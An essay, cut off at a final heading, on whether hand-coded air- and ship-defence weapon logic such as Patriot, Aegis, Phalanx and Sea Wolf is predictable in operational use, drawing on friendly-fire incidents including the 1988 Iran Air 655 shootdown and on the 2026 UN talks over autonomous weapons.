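# Was hand-coded weapon logic ever predictable in operational use?

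## Written weapon rules and the claim that they are predictable

Air-defence weapons detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify them and shoot at those their rules mark as threats. Several of the best known use rule-based, or hand-coded, logic, which is software that makes decisions by following conditions and thresholds people wrote. They include Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system of the US Army; Aegis, which links the radars and missiles of US Navy warships; and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at short range. A learned model instead makes decisions using parameters that a computer has fitted to data, with no written rule for when to fire.

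A hand-coded weapon can have inspectable rules without anyone foreseeing what it will do. Inspectability means that someone with the code can, in principle, read the rules and trace why an input leads to an output. Practical foresight means that someone correctly forecast a behaviour before it did harm, in enough detail to act on. People often consider hand-coded weapons more predictable than learned ones because their rules can be read, but this confuses inspectability with foresight. An Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, all under rules that people had written.

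### From radar echo to launch

A radar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance: an echo that returns after 400 microseconds has covered 120 kilometres there and back, so the object is 60 kilometres away. The direction of the beam gives bearing and height. A single echo gives no course, so the software compares each new echo with the expected positions of known objects, and either adds it to an existing record or opens a new one. This record, called a track, holds the object's position, speed, height, heading and an identifying number. Later stages work only from the track, so if the software has merged the echoes of two objects, or opened a record for an object that does not exist, the mistake carries through to them.

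Classification determines what kind of object the track is: an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's emissions. Rule-based software does this by comparing the track's numbers with written limits on, for example, speed, height and dive angle. Identification determines whose object it is. The usual tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a broken set or an out-of-date code also produces silence. The last step is engagement, in which the system checks whether the object threatens something the unit has to protect, whether a missile can reach it in time and whether the orders in force allow a shot.

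John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) divides the system's engagement sequence into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People add outside information while the radar detects and classifies objects, apply the rules of engagement, and can abort a missile in flight. The choice of mode changes only the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

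This changes only one cell of a table, but it reverses the effect of doing nothing. When a crew hesitates, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches a missile in automatic mode, even on a wrong classification, unless someone catches the error in the seconds available. Hawley adds that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the engagement logic while it ran. In *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, describes the basic sequence as one in which a sensor produces data, an analysis step determines the action, and force follows, with no human engagement along the way. Written thresholds are one way to carry out the analysis step.

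### Three senses of "predictable"

Engineers, lawyers and commanders use the word for at least three properties, and it helps to give each a name.

A weapon is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. Written rules with no random element are repeatable, and so is a learned model whose parameters stay fixed after training, so repeatability does not distinguish them. However, the inputs to a working system include things that few people think of as inputs, such as the order in which messages reach the computer.

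A weapon has a known envelope if its makers and testers have established how it behaves across its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which they specified and tested it. They establish this through flights, simulations or proofs, and only for the conditions that someone thought to list.

A weapon is predictable in operational use if a commander can say what it will do at a particular place and time, given the traffic, weather, nearby radars and enemy. Much of the information needed for that forecast is outside the weapon, so reading the code more closely will not supply it.

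### A rule with three thresholds

An invented rule shows how far apart these properties can lie. Suppose a battery in automatic mode treats a track as an attacking missile, and fires, when all three of these conditions hold:

- speed over the ground is at least 300 metres per second;
- the object is losing height at 60 metres per second or more;
- its present heading, extended in a straight line, passes within 3 kilometres of the radar.

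Anyone can read this rule in a minute and apply it by hand, and the same three numbers always give the same answer. A friendly jet may fly past the battery on its way home.

| Flight | Speed (m/s) | Descent (m/s) | Passing distance (km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 280 | 50 | 4.0 | holds fire |
| With a tailwind | 305 | 50 | 4.0 | holds fire |
| With a steeper descent | 280 | 65 | 4.0 | holds fire |
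| On a route shifted round a storm | 280 | 50 | 2.5 | holds fire |
| With all three | 305 | 65 | 2.5 | fires |

A tester who starts from the ordinary return and changes one condition at a time gets four harmless results and no launch. Changing any two conditions together is also harmless. Only one of the eight combinations kills the pilot, and it requires a wind, an instruction from a controller and a detour, none of which appears in the software.

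Predicting how often the battery will fire at friendly aircraft also requires knowing how often the circumstances in the rule coincide, not just how common each one is. Say that 100 friendly aircraft pass each day, that one flight in five has the tailwind, one in ten makes the steep descent and one in twenty takes the nearer route. If the three are independent, they coincide on 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 of flights, which comes to one launch at a friendly aircraft every ten days. But one storm can cause all three. Suppose that pilots make the steep descent on half of the flights with the tailwind and on no others, and that controllers order the nearer route on half of the steep descents and on no other flights. Every flight on the nearer route then meets the full rule, and the battery fires at friendly aircraft five times a day. That is fifty times as often, with the same code and the same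 three frequencies, because the weather makes the circumstances coincide.

The rule also uses measured values, which can differ from the true ones. A jet flying at 298 metres per second is below the limit of 300, but if the radar's readings vary around the true speed with a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, about one reading in three will be 300 or above. Two identical flights can therefore end differently even though the software always gives the same output for the same input.

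Testers could also vary the three quantities together. With ten values for each, a simulator can run all 1,000 combinations, and the testers would then know this small rule's behaviour very well. Real engagement logic has many more conditions. Twenty true-or-false conditions make 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years to test at one a minute. Complexity like this can shrink a known envelope even without machine learning.

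Narrowing the conditions in which the weapon operates may make it predictable again, without any change to its software. If the commander orders friendly pilots to stay below 250 metres per second near the battery, no friendly track comes close to meeting the rule, provided that the pilots comply and the radar measures correctly.

### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

The claim that written weapon rules are predictable is usually implied by a comparison with AI. The Turkish outlet Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), notes that some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and that AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, depending on its design and use. The implied comparison is with weapons whose logic people wrote. In this modest form the claim is reasonable. An investigator with the source code of a rule-based system can normally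 find the condition that led to a launch, which is very useful after an accident.

The ambitious form of the claim holds that people who own a readable rule can say in advance how it will behave in the field. Armed forces seldom say this outright, but they have acted as if something like it were true. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War with "unwarranted trust" in Patriot's automatic mode. By his account, that trust came from self-congratulation over the war rather than from inspecting the logic.

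His own view of written rules is close to the opposite. In studies that ran from the late 1970s until Patriot was fielded in 1984, he and his colleagues judged the system's engagement algorithms too "brittle" to use in automatic mode against ordinary aircraft, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The history of the code gives this judgement some support. An engineer at the prime contractor told him that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a US anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything coming in would be a warhead and the tolerance for error was very high. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded air, with friendly aircraft in it. The rules were still as readable in Patriot, but they had been written for different conditions.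 At first the Army's guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. That changed with the Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to handle each shot by hand.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode, and he says it had no effect. His account calls for some caution because he wrote it 25 years later, it vindicates him, and much of it rests on remembered conversations. He based the warning on research into how people work with automation and on his experience of air defence, so even if it was as good as he remembers, it is not evidence that people can foresee a system's behaviour by reading its rules. The episode does show that a specialist and a system's owners can have opposite expectations of the system even when its rules are fully written down.

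He writes that US policy on human supervision did little to settle the matter. Automated air defences had operated for roughly twenty years under a requirement of "positive human control", similar to the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Nobody had clearly defined positive human control, he says, and officials considered the requirement met even when it meant little more than a person sitting at the console.

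### Predictability at the Red Cross and in the UN talks

Military AI gave diplomats and lawyers a reason to say more exactly what they wanted from a predictable weapon. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), an early study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that a system should do what people expect for reasons they can follow. A short written rule is easy to understand, which may be why people also assume it is predictable. Holland Michel also asks what level of each is appropriate "in any given instance of use", so the standard depends on the occasion as well as the machine. In *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the study, UNIDIR said it was still unclear how anyone could measure or enforce such thresholds.

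The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, had meanwhile focused on whether commanders could foresee a weapon's effects. In a paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) called the consequences of using autonomous weapons unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and the timing. In its position of 12 May 2021, it asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. In its legal position paper, the ICRC (2026) again argued that the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where, because sensor data and a general target profile trigger the strike.

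This argument applies equally whether a person wrote the target profile or a computer fitted it. Patriot's crew faces that uncertainty in automatic mode, as does the crew of the invented battery above. Taken strictly, the description would make every autonomous weapon unpredictable, and the word "sufficiently" keeps the proposed ban from covering them all. For the weapons that stay legal, the ICRC's 2021 position calls for effective human supervision and for limits on types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on situations where civilians are present. Most of these measures simplify the setting, as the speed limit for friendly jets did.

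States have debated the same question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted elements of a possible instrument. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of such weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires in the circumstances of use. The draft does not contain the word "predictable". At consultations in January 2026, some participants complained that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, which follows disarmament meetings.

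The language returned in the draft of July 2026, which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records this with approval. When the experts met from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, should be predictable. The exchange that followed is in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The proposal was a larger step than it sounds, because testers can establish how a weapon operates on a test range, but its effects depend on which aircraft happen to be passing.

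Pakistan's delegate drew nearly the distinction on which the invented rule depends. He said predictability meant that people can anticipate a system's behaviour, and reliability meant that the system behaves that way consistently. Without predictability, he argued, nobody can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful. Russia's delegate replied, in effect, that the terms had no clear content, and would not accept them without definitions. The United States objected to the separate ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, calling it unclear and already covered by existing prohibitions. Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom accepted the idea of predictability, but wanted a qualifier such as "sufficiently" or "adequately" before "predictable". The chair had just removed such a qualifier as ambiguous. The British delegate also pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct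 legal meaning, as the United Nations transcript of the continued debate shows. On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft and told delegates that he had clarified what the disputed terms meant and required in this context.

These talks may also apply to older weapons. The December draft covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks, including weapons whose target parameters were set by a person, such as someone who wrote a threshold. On 4 September the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever it was designed for; the group had considered tests based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. In the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised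 beforehand, including for self-protection. That reading would allow several ship and base defences.

The experts adopted their report by consensus (United Nations transcript of the next preparatory meeting, 2026), and the convention's Seventh Review Conference considered it in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate, which gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and again urged a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

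### Four questions for each case

Definitions alone cannot show whether written rules have given anyone foresight. Accidents, trials and near misses can, if each one faces the same questions.

- Could the owners of the code read the rule? This is inspectability, and the owners are the manufacturer and the armed service that holds the software. A crew at a console, or an allied pilot overhead, may never see a line of it.
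- Could its effect in that setting be worked out from the rule? Tracing a launch back to a threshold afterwards is much easier than seeing it coming. With the invented battery, the reader of the rule would also have needed the wind, the descent and the detour, all together and beforehand.
- Did anyone warn beforehand, and by what means? The means could be reading the code, a mathematical proof, a test, an exercise or data from the field. If the useful warnings came from exercises and field data, the readable rule did little of the work, since people can run exercises on a learned model as well. The timing matters too. A common account has it that faults in these weapons surfaced only in combat, yet Hawley writes that operational tests, trials by a system's ordinary users in conditions meant to resemble combat, had produced some of the same kinds of incident as the shootdowns of 2003 before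 they happened.
- Did anyone act on the warning? An institution can ignore a good forecast, and the accident that follows then counts against the institution rather than against the possibility of forecasting. A warning too vague to act on gives no such excuse, and it falls short of practical foresight even when events bear it out.

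## Short-range ship defences: Phalanx and Sea Wolf

If readable rules let people predict a weapon's behaviour anywhere, they should do so for the weapons that defend a ship at a range of a few kilometres. These weapons have one job, they mostly work over open sea, and an object has to meet very few conditions before they fire on it.

### How Phalanx selects a target

A Phalanx mount carries a 20-millimetre gun, two radars and its own computer. One radar sweeps the sky and sea around the ship. Besides an object's distance and direction, the computer works out how fast it is approaching, from the shift in the echo's frequency. Public descriptions of the selection logic come down to three tests:

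- the object is getting closer to the ship;
- its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit;
- its heading, or a turn it could still make, would bring it to the ship.

The limits are not public. When an object passes all three tests, the tracking radar follows it, the mount turns toward it, and the computer aims ahead of it so that the rounds meet it. In automatic mode, the gun then fires. The tracking radar also follows the outgoing rounds, and the computer uses the distance by which they miss to correct the aim.

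Phalanx takes about three seconds to react to a new target and opens fire at 2,000 yards (1.8 kilometres), according to the blog Naval Gazing (2021). A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in six seconds. The gun has an automatic mode because a sailor who took those seconds to decide whether to fire would be too late.

The computer does not check for an IFF reply, compare the object with a list of expected flights, or account for what lies beyond the object along the line of fire. The mount has blocked sectors that stop it from shooting into its own ship's masts and deckhouses, but these are fixed to the hull and do not protect other vessels nearby. Anyone who knows this can fill in the table below without seeing the code. Chaff, in the last row, is a cloud of metal-coated fibres that a ship launches to give an incoming missile a false radar echo.

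| Object | Getting closer | Within speed limits | Could reach the ship | In automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | yes | yes | yes | fires |
| Friendly jet flying low towards the ship | yes | yes | yes | fires |
| The same jet, flying away | no | yes | no | holds fire |
| Aircraft towing a practice target towards the ship | yes | yes | yes | fires |
| Chaff cloud drifting on the wind | perhaps | no | perhaps | holds fire |

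### USS Jarrett and the decoys, 1991

The forecast failed in the chaff row. On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait, and the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles off her port side. Iraqi forces fired an anti-ship missile from the shore, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. Missouri launched chaff during the engagement. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin plating and a guest cabin, and the others left dents. Nobody was hurt.

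That is the US Defense Department's version, in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, which attributes the burst to a gun that "malfunctioned" for "some reason". Another edition, GulfLINK's *TAB H*, reports that the gun experienced "an anomaly". Neither edition identifies a broken part, a wrong setting or a condition in the software. The investigators were tracing people whom depleted-uranium ammunition might have harmed, so they had little reason to examine the gun's logic. That they named no cause is therefore weak evidence that no one found it.

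Whether the gun fired in line with the three tests depends on what its radar was tracking. A settled chaff cloud drifts with the wind, at perhaps 10 metres per second, and a sensible minimum speed for missiles would exclude it. If the gun fired at such a cloud, it acted against its published logic. But a chaff round is small and fast for a few seconds after launch, and it might have passed the tests. In that case the gun worked as written, and the forecast in the table's last row was too simple because it left out the launch.

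Accounts also differ on the order of events. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the burst came later that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff. The article also reports that in the real attack, Jarrett's Phalanx had held fire because the missile was outside its range, and Missouri's own four mounts did not fire either.

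In both versions, a friendly ship was within reach of the rounds. Missouri was about twice as far from Jarrett as the range at which a Phalanx opens fire, but that range limits only which targets the gun engages, and rounds that miss keep going. GulfLINK mentions no hold-fire order and no no-fire sector towards the battleship. An officer who had a chart and knew that the gun ignored whatever was behind its target could have foreseen that any burst towards Missouri would be dangerous, but it was much harder to foresee what would set one off.

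### The Japanese destroyer Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft was towing a practice target for Yugiri's gunners to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up.

This outcome is easy to derive from the geometry in the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which draws on press and other unofficial sources. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots (175 metres per second), and the target followed 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind. If they were heading straight for the ship, the aircraft came within 2,000 yards about half a minute before the target did. At that moment the target was still more than seven kilometres from the ship. The aircraft met all three tests and was the only thing in range.

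At first, a Japanese navy official spoke of a possible mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), and the two countries halted live firing by the ships until investigators had finished. Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported that Japan's naval chief later blamed the crew. In October, Japan's Defense Agency concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for missing the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996)).

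A check on the aircraft's position before firing makes sense only if the people who planned the exercise understood that the gun would fire on the aircraft as readily as on the target. They had predicted this specific behaviour and set a procedure to guard against it, which failed because an officer skipped the check. The three tests and the length of the cable were enough to make the prediction without the source code.

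### Sea Wolf before the Falklands

Sea Wolf, a British short-range missile system, chose its targets in much the same way as Phalanx but performed more steps before and after the choice. Lieutenant-Commander R. J. Edwards, a naval engineer writing in the mid-1980s, describes the original version in *Seawolf Sitrep* as a "totally automatic weapon system". A surveillance radar found objects, and the computer formed tracks and assessed each one's closing speed and crossing distance (how far from the ship the object would pass). It then ranked the threats, assigned a tracking radar and a launcher, and fired two missiles, which the tracker steered along its line of sight to the target. Each tracker could handle one target at a time. The Type 22 frigates, including HMS Broadsword and HMS Brilliant, had two trackers and two launchers.

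The Royal Navy tested Sea Wolf at Woomera in Australia, at Aberporth in Wales and aboard HMS Penelope before it went to sea in HMS Broadsword in 1978. In a standard performance test the crew had to detect and track 4.5-inch shells fired towards the ship, and in practice firings a Sea Wolf missile often destroyed the shell. These impressive results are good evidence of how the system handled small, fast objects that arrived one at a time on a smooth path.

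The trials also exposed a weakness, which the engineers understood from the physics. When an object flies just above the water, the radar also picks up its reflection and cannot easily tell its true height. Calm seas make this worse. The engineers therefore added a television camera, and a sailor normally tracked low targets by hand, keeping them on the crosswire. Studies completed in 1978 recommended a second radar with a narrower beam, which would have restored automatic control. After trial firings of several designs, the navy chose a new tracker in early 1982, with the first deliveries due in September 1984. The forecast was correct and the navy was acting on it, but the war began before the new tracker was delivered.

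### HMS Brilliant, 12 May 1982

In the Falklands the attackers were mostly piloted jets carrying bombs. On 12 May two waves of Argentine A-4 Skyhawks attacked Brilliant and the destroyer HMS Glasgow. Brilliant's Sea Wolf shot down two of the aircraft and a third crashed while trying to evade, according to the official account in The Gazette. In the second wave, the pilots' tactics kept Brilliant's system from locking on, according to the Royal Naval Association's *HMS Glasgow survives bomb attack*. A bomb hit Glasgow and damaged her engines without exploding.

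The same weapon had opposite results against the same type of aircraft on the same day. One possible reason is the crossing distance. For an aircraft 5 kilometres away, a turn of 10 degrees moves the predicted passing point by almost 900 metres. A weaving aircraft, unlike a shell, can therefore change the prediction from a hit on the ship to a wide miss and back within seconds. A designer who knew the rule could have worked out this effect on paper. The accounts of 12 May do not establish that it caused the difference in results.

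### HMS Broadsword, 21 to 25 May 1982

HMS Broadsword's *Report of Proceedings 20* (1982), Captain W. R. Canning's official report, covers the worst days of the following fortnight. On 21 May, in the narrow Falkland Sound, echoes from the hills cluttered the radar so badly that the crew soon preferred visual aiming. They could fire only two missiles all day, although Canning estimated that 35 to 40 aircraft attacked the ships in the Sound. Within a day, he had concluded from this experience that the ships' air defences were inadequate against the threat in such confined water. He suggested posting a Type 42 destroyer, with its long-range Sea Dart missiles, and a Type 22 frigate, with Sea Wolf, together to the west. His superiors acted on this by sending the destroyer HMS Coventry to join him.

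Coventry and Broadsword did well at first. Coventry's Sea Darts brought down aircraft on the morning and afternoon of 25 May, using Broadsword's radar to find the targets. Shortly after six in the evening by the report's time, two Skyhawks approached from the direction of Pebble Island, flying very low and close together and leaving a visible wake on a calm sea. "They should have been committing suicide," Canning wrote. Sea Wolf locked on at 6.5 nautical miles (about 12 kilometres), when its computer registered the aircraft as a single target. The computer then registered two targets, and the system lost track of both. Standard drills failed to recover it. One bomb hit Broadsword and passed out through her flight deck, wrecking a helicopter.

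The split can be explained without a fault. Edwards gives the beam width of a tracking radar like Sea Wolf's as two to three degrees. A two-degree beam spans about 420 metres at 12 kilometres and about 105 metres at 3 kilometres. Two aircraft flying side by side, 150 metres apart, can therefore fall within one beam at long range and separate as they approach. The problem was the software's response. According to *25th May 1982*, a history on a website about HMS Coventry, the two new contacts had equal priority, the computer reset, and the launcher returned to its stowed position. The site says that the makers had built the system to kill single incoming missiles.

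The system's specification could have misled an analyst. Each tracker took one target and Broadsword had two trackers, so on paper she could handle two aircraft. The system failed when one target became two after it had locked on, which a test with two aircraft flying close together at a ship could have revealed. Edwards mentions no such test, and none with a friendly ship crossing the line of fire. His article was a short overview that deliberately left out performance data, so the omission does not prove that nobody ran one. If someone did, it had not led to a fix by May 1982.

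Within a minute another pair of Skyhawks approached. Broadsword's forward tracker locked on to one, but seconds before launch Coventry turned to starboard across the line of fire, and the radar lost its lock. According to the HMS Coventry site, her captain had first ordered a turn to port, then reversed it to keep the aircraft on her starboard side. Bombs struck Coventry, which capsized. The Royal Navy's *Anniversary of Black Tuesday* (2021) records that she remains the last British warship lost to enemy action. Sailors could have predicted that Sea Wolf would not fire through a friendly ship, but they could not have learned from its code whether a ship would be in the way, because that depended on a helm order given in another vessel.

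### How far a simple rule can be trusted

Cases like Phalanx provide the best argument for written rules. Its logic is short enough for an officer to remember, and the officer can correctly predict from it that in automatic mode the gun will shoot at anything fast that comes at the ship, including friendly aircraft. The short range matters just as much, because a circle with a radius of 2,000 yards covers only about ten square kilometres, and a captain can often say which friendly aircraft will enter it in the next hour. A missile battery with a range of 100 kilometres covers about 3,000 times that area, roughly the size of Belgium, and its commander depends on other people to know who is there. With Phalanx, acting on the prediction can be as simple as keeping friendly jets from flying at the ship.

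However, the forecast depends on reliable tracks. On 25 May, Sea Wolf's measures of closing speed and crossing distance described the attackers well enough, but the number of tracks disrupted the system.

Acting on the forecast also carries a risk, because a captain who distrusts the automatic mode will leave it off. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 of her crew. Captain Glenn Brindel said he had kept Phalanx in manual mode and had no time to switch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Investigators suspected that the gun was not in full working order, though the newspaper's sources knew of no evidence that it would have failed to fire in automatic. Missouri's four mounts were also on standby in a war zone until the alarm on 25 February 1991.

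This habit makes the small number of known accidents hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a navy keeps 300 such guns for 20 years and one of them fires on a friend by itself. That is one accident in 6,000 gun-years, but if crews used automatic mode 1 per cent of the time, it is one in 60 gun-years of automatic operation. The public accounts of the Phalanx accidents don't give the hours in automatic mode, so they support neither rate. Even a record with no accidents would only set an upper limit on the rate for the hours that crews actually used automatic mode. The Yugiri accident does not belong in the count, because an officer ordered the gun to fire.

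Two accidents can still show that a kind of failure is possible and what circumstances produced it. Sea Wolf's hours at sea were also a poor guide to how it would perform in combat. Broadsword had carried the system for about four years before the war, but Brilliant's failure to lock on and the loss of Coventry came less than two weeks apart. The engineers already knew that the system had trouble with low targets over calm water. Attackers flying in close pairs may well have been new to it, although pilots ordinarily fly that way.

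## Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

Phalanx and the original Sea Wolf worked mainly from their own ship's sensors. Aegis ships also exchange tracks with other ships and aircraft over a radio data network (Link 11 in 1988), so a message from another ship or aircraft can change a track on their screens. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

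In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Rear Admiral Fogarty of US Central Command reconstructed the engagement from the cruiser's data tapes, radio recordings and testimony. Most later accounts use his inquiry as their source, including those that disagree with him.

### What the software decided

Aegis did not classify the airliner as a fighter, whereas Patriot software misclassified allied aircraft in 2003. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system also did not fire by itself. Captain Will Rogers turned a key to permit the launch, and his crew then had to complete a sequence of button presses. One sailor had already asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles, and the software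 rejected each request because another operator had not completed the authorisation.

The ship was running written rules with thresholds that morning. One automatically labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which no airliner does. Another alerted an operator to any inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 nautical miles away. The airliner flew through that band towards the ship, yet the tapes show that no target set off an alert during the engagement. Fogarty does not explain this. The rule may have had a further condition that his one-line summary omits, but anyone predicting from the summary would have expected an alert.

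The most harmful rule was an order to people. The regional command had told its ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a sailor applied the label as the airliner crossed the coast. Bandar Abbas was a joint civil and military airfield with ten airline flights scheduled for that day. A reader of the order could have predicted, without any software, that all ten would be presumed enemies. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, said afterwards that he would have the order corrected.

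### Seven minutes, as recorded and as reported

The flight took off at 06:47 GMT (10:17 in Iran), 27 minutes late, while Vincennes and another American warship were in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of Vincennes's two guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the captain was directing the fight.

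Airliners reply to IFF interrogations in Mode III, which military aircraft also use. Only military aircraft use Mode II. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | On the data tapes | What people aboard said or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet, Mode III only | "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, Mode III only | an F-14 fighter, after a Mode II code on one console |
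| 06:51 | 28 | about 7,000 feet, climbing | the ship will fire at 20 miles; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 06:52 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 to about 10,000 feet | some operators later recalled a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | reports of falling height from about 15 miles |
| 06:54:05 | about 11 | above 12,000 feet, climbing | the captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots, missile hits | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots, in the ship's later report |

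The Pentagon's first public account followed the last column. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour, at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The ship's figure of 445 knots is 512 miles an hour. The tapes never show the airliner descending before the missile hit or flying faster than 385 knots.

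### One aircraft, two numbers

When Vincennes detected the airliner on radar, the cruiser reported it over Link 11 as track 4474. Within about a minute, the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, was reporting the same aircraft as track 4131. If both numbers had stayed in use, other ships would have seen two aircraft instead of one. The software on Vincennes therefore matched the two tracks, kept the frigate's number and sent a message dropping 4474, an action Fogarty calls correct.

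At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester, outside the Strait of Hormuz, joined the network and reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman under track number 4474. In the next minute, an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 on his console for five seconds. The console data placed the aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, flying at 448 knots. Forty seconds later the number dropped out of the cruiser's system.

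The tapes establish all of that. The renumbering explanation adds that someone asked about the approaching aircraft by its old track number and received an answer about the strike aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents this as fact, saying that Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper written more than five years after the shootdown, calls the swapped numbers "one possible explanation".

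The recordings have two gaps where the explanation needs evidence. Investigators could not extract the console actions of the captain and his two senior advisers, so nobody can establish whether any of them called up track number 4474. The recorder taped the ship's radio circuits, but Fogarty's list of the taped circuits omits the two internal voice circuits on which the crew reported the airliner's altitude.

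The speed fits the explanation well. Several of the crew remembered the approaching aircraft flying at about 450 knots, close to the strike aircraft's 448 and far from the airliner's 380. Some operators also placed the start of the descent between 25 and 20 miles, a stretch the airliner crossed in the same minute that the operator selected 4474. However, the falling wreck may also have produced the higher speed. Fogarty lists only the wreck's heights after the missile hit, so this cannot be ruled out.

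The timing fits less well. By Fogarty's estimate, the captain was still receiving correct heights until about 06:53:45. If the operator selected 4474 between 06:52 and 06:53, the number was gone from the system no later than about 06:53:44, so a later query would have found no such track. The distance is also a problem, because a console that displayed the strike aircraft's speed and height also displayed it as 110 miles away, on a different bearing. The explanation therefore requires the operator to have overlooked this, which is possible in a hurry.

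In one of his opinions, Fogarty writes that no track "crossover" occurred, because no two aircraft held the airliner's number, 4131, on Link 11 at the same time. This is consistent with the tapes, which show that the airliner's old number, 4474, passed to another aircraft. His opinion rules out two aircraft sharing 4131 but leaves open whether anyone used the old number.

The merging rule was an intended part of the system, so its designers knew of it. At least one operator on Vincennes noticed the change of number and recalled that it happened when the airliner was more than 30 miles away. A careful reader could have predicted from the rule alone that a track's number might change during an approach. But the reader could not have predicted a false report of a dive without also knowing that another ship would reuse the old number within three minutes and that someone would ask for the airliner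 by a number he had memorised. Testing the software on a single ship would not have produced either event.

Fogarty's exhibits include a naval message of June 1988 titled "Aegis Link Interoperability". The navy was evidently paying some attention to how Aegis exchanged tracks a month before the shootdown, but the title alone does not show that anyone had foreseen this problem. Aegis ships had trouble with shared tracks again in trials in 1998 and before a shootdown in 2024.

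### A reply from somewhere else

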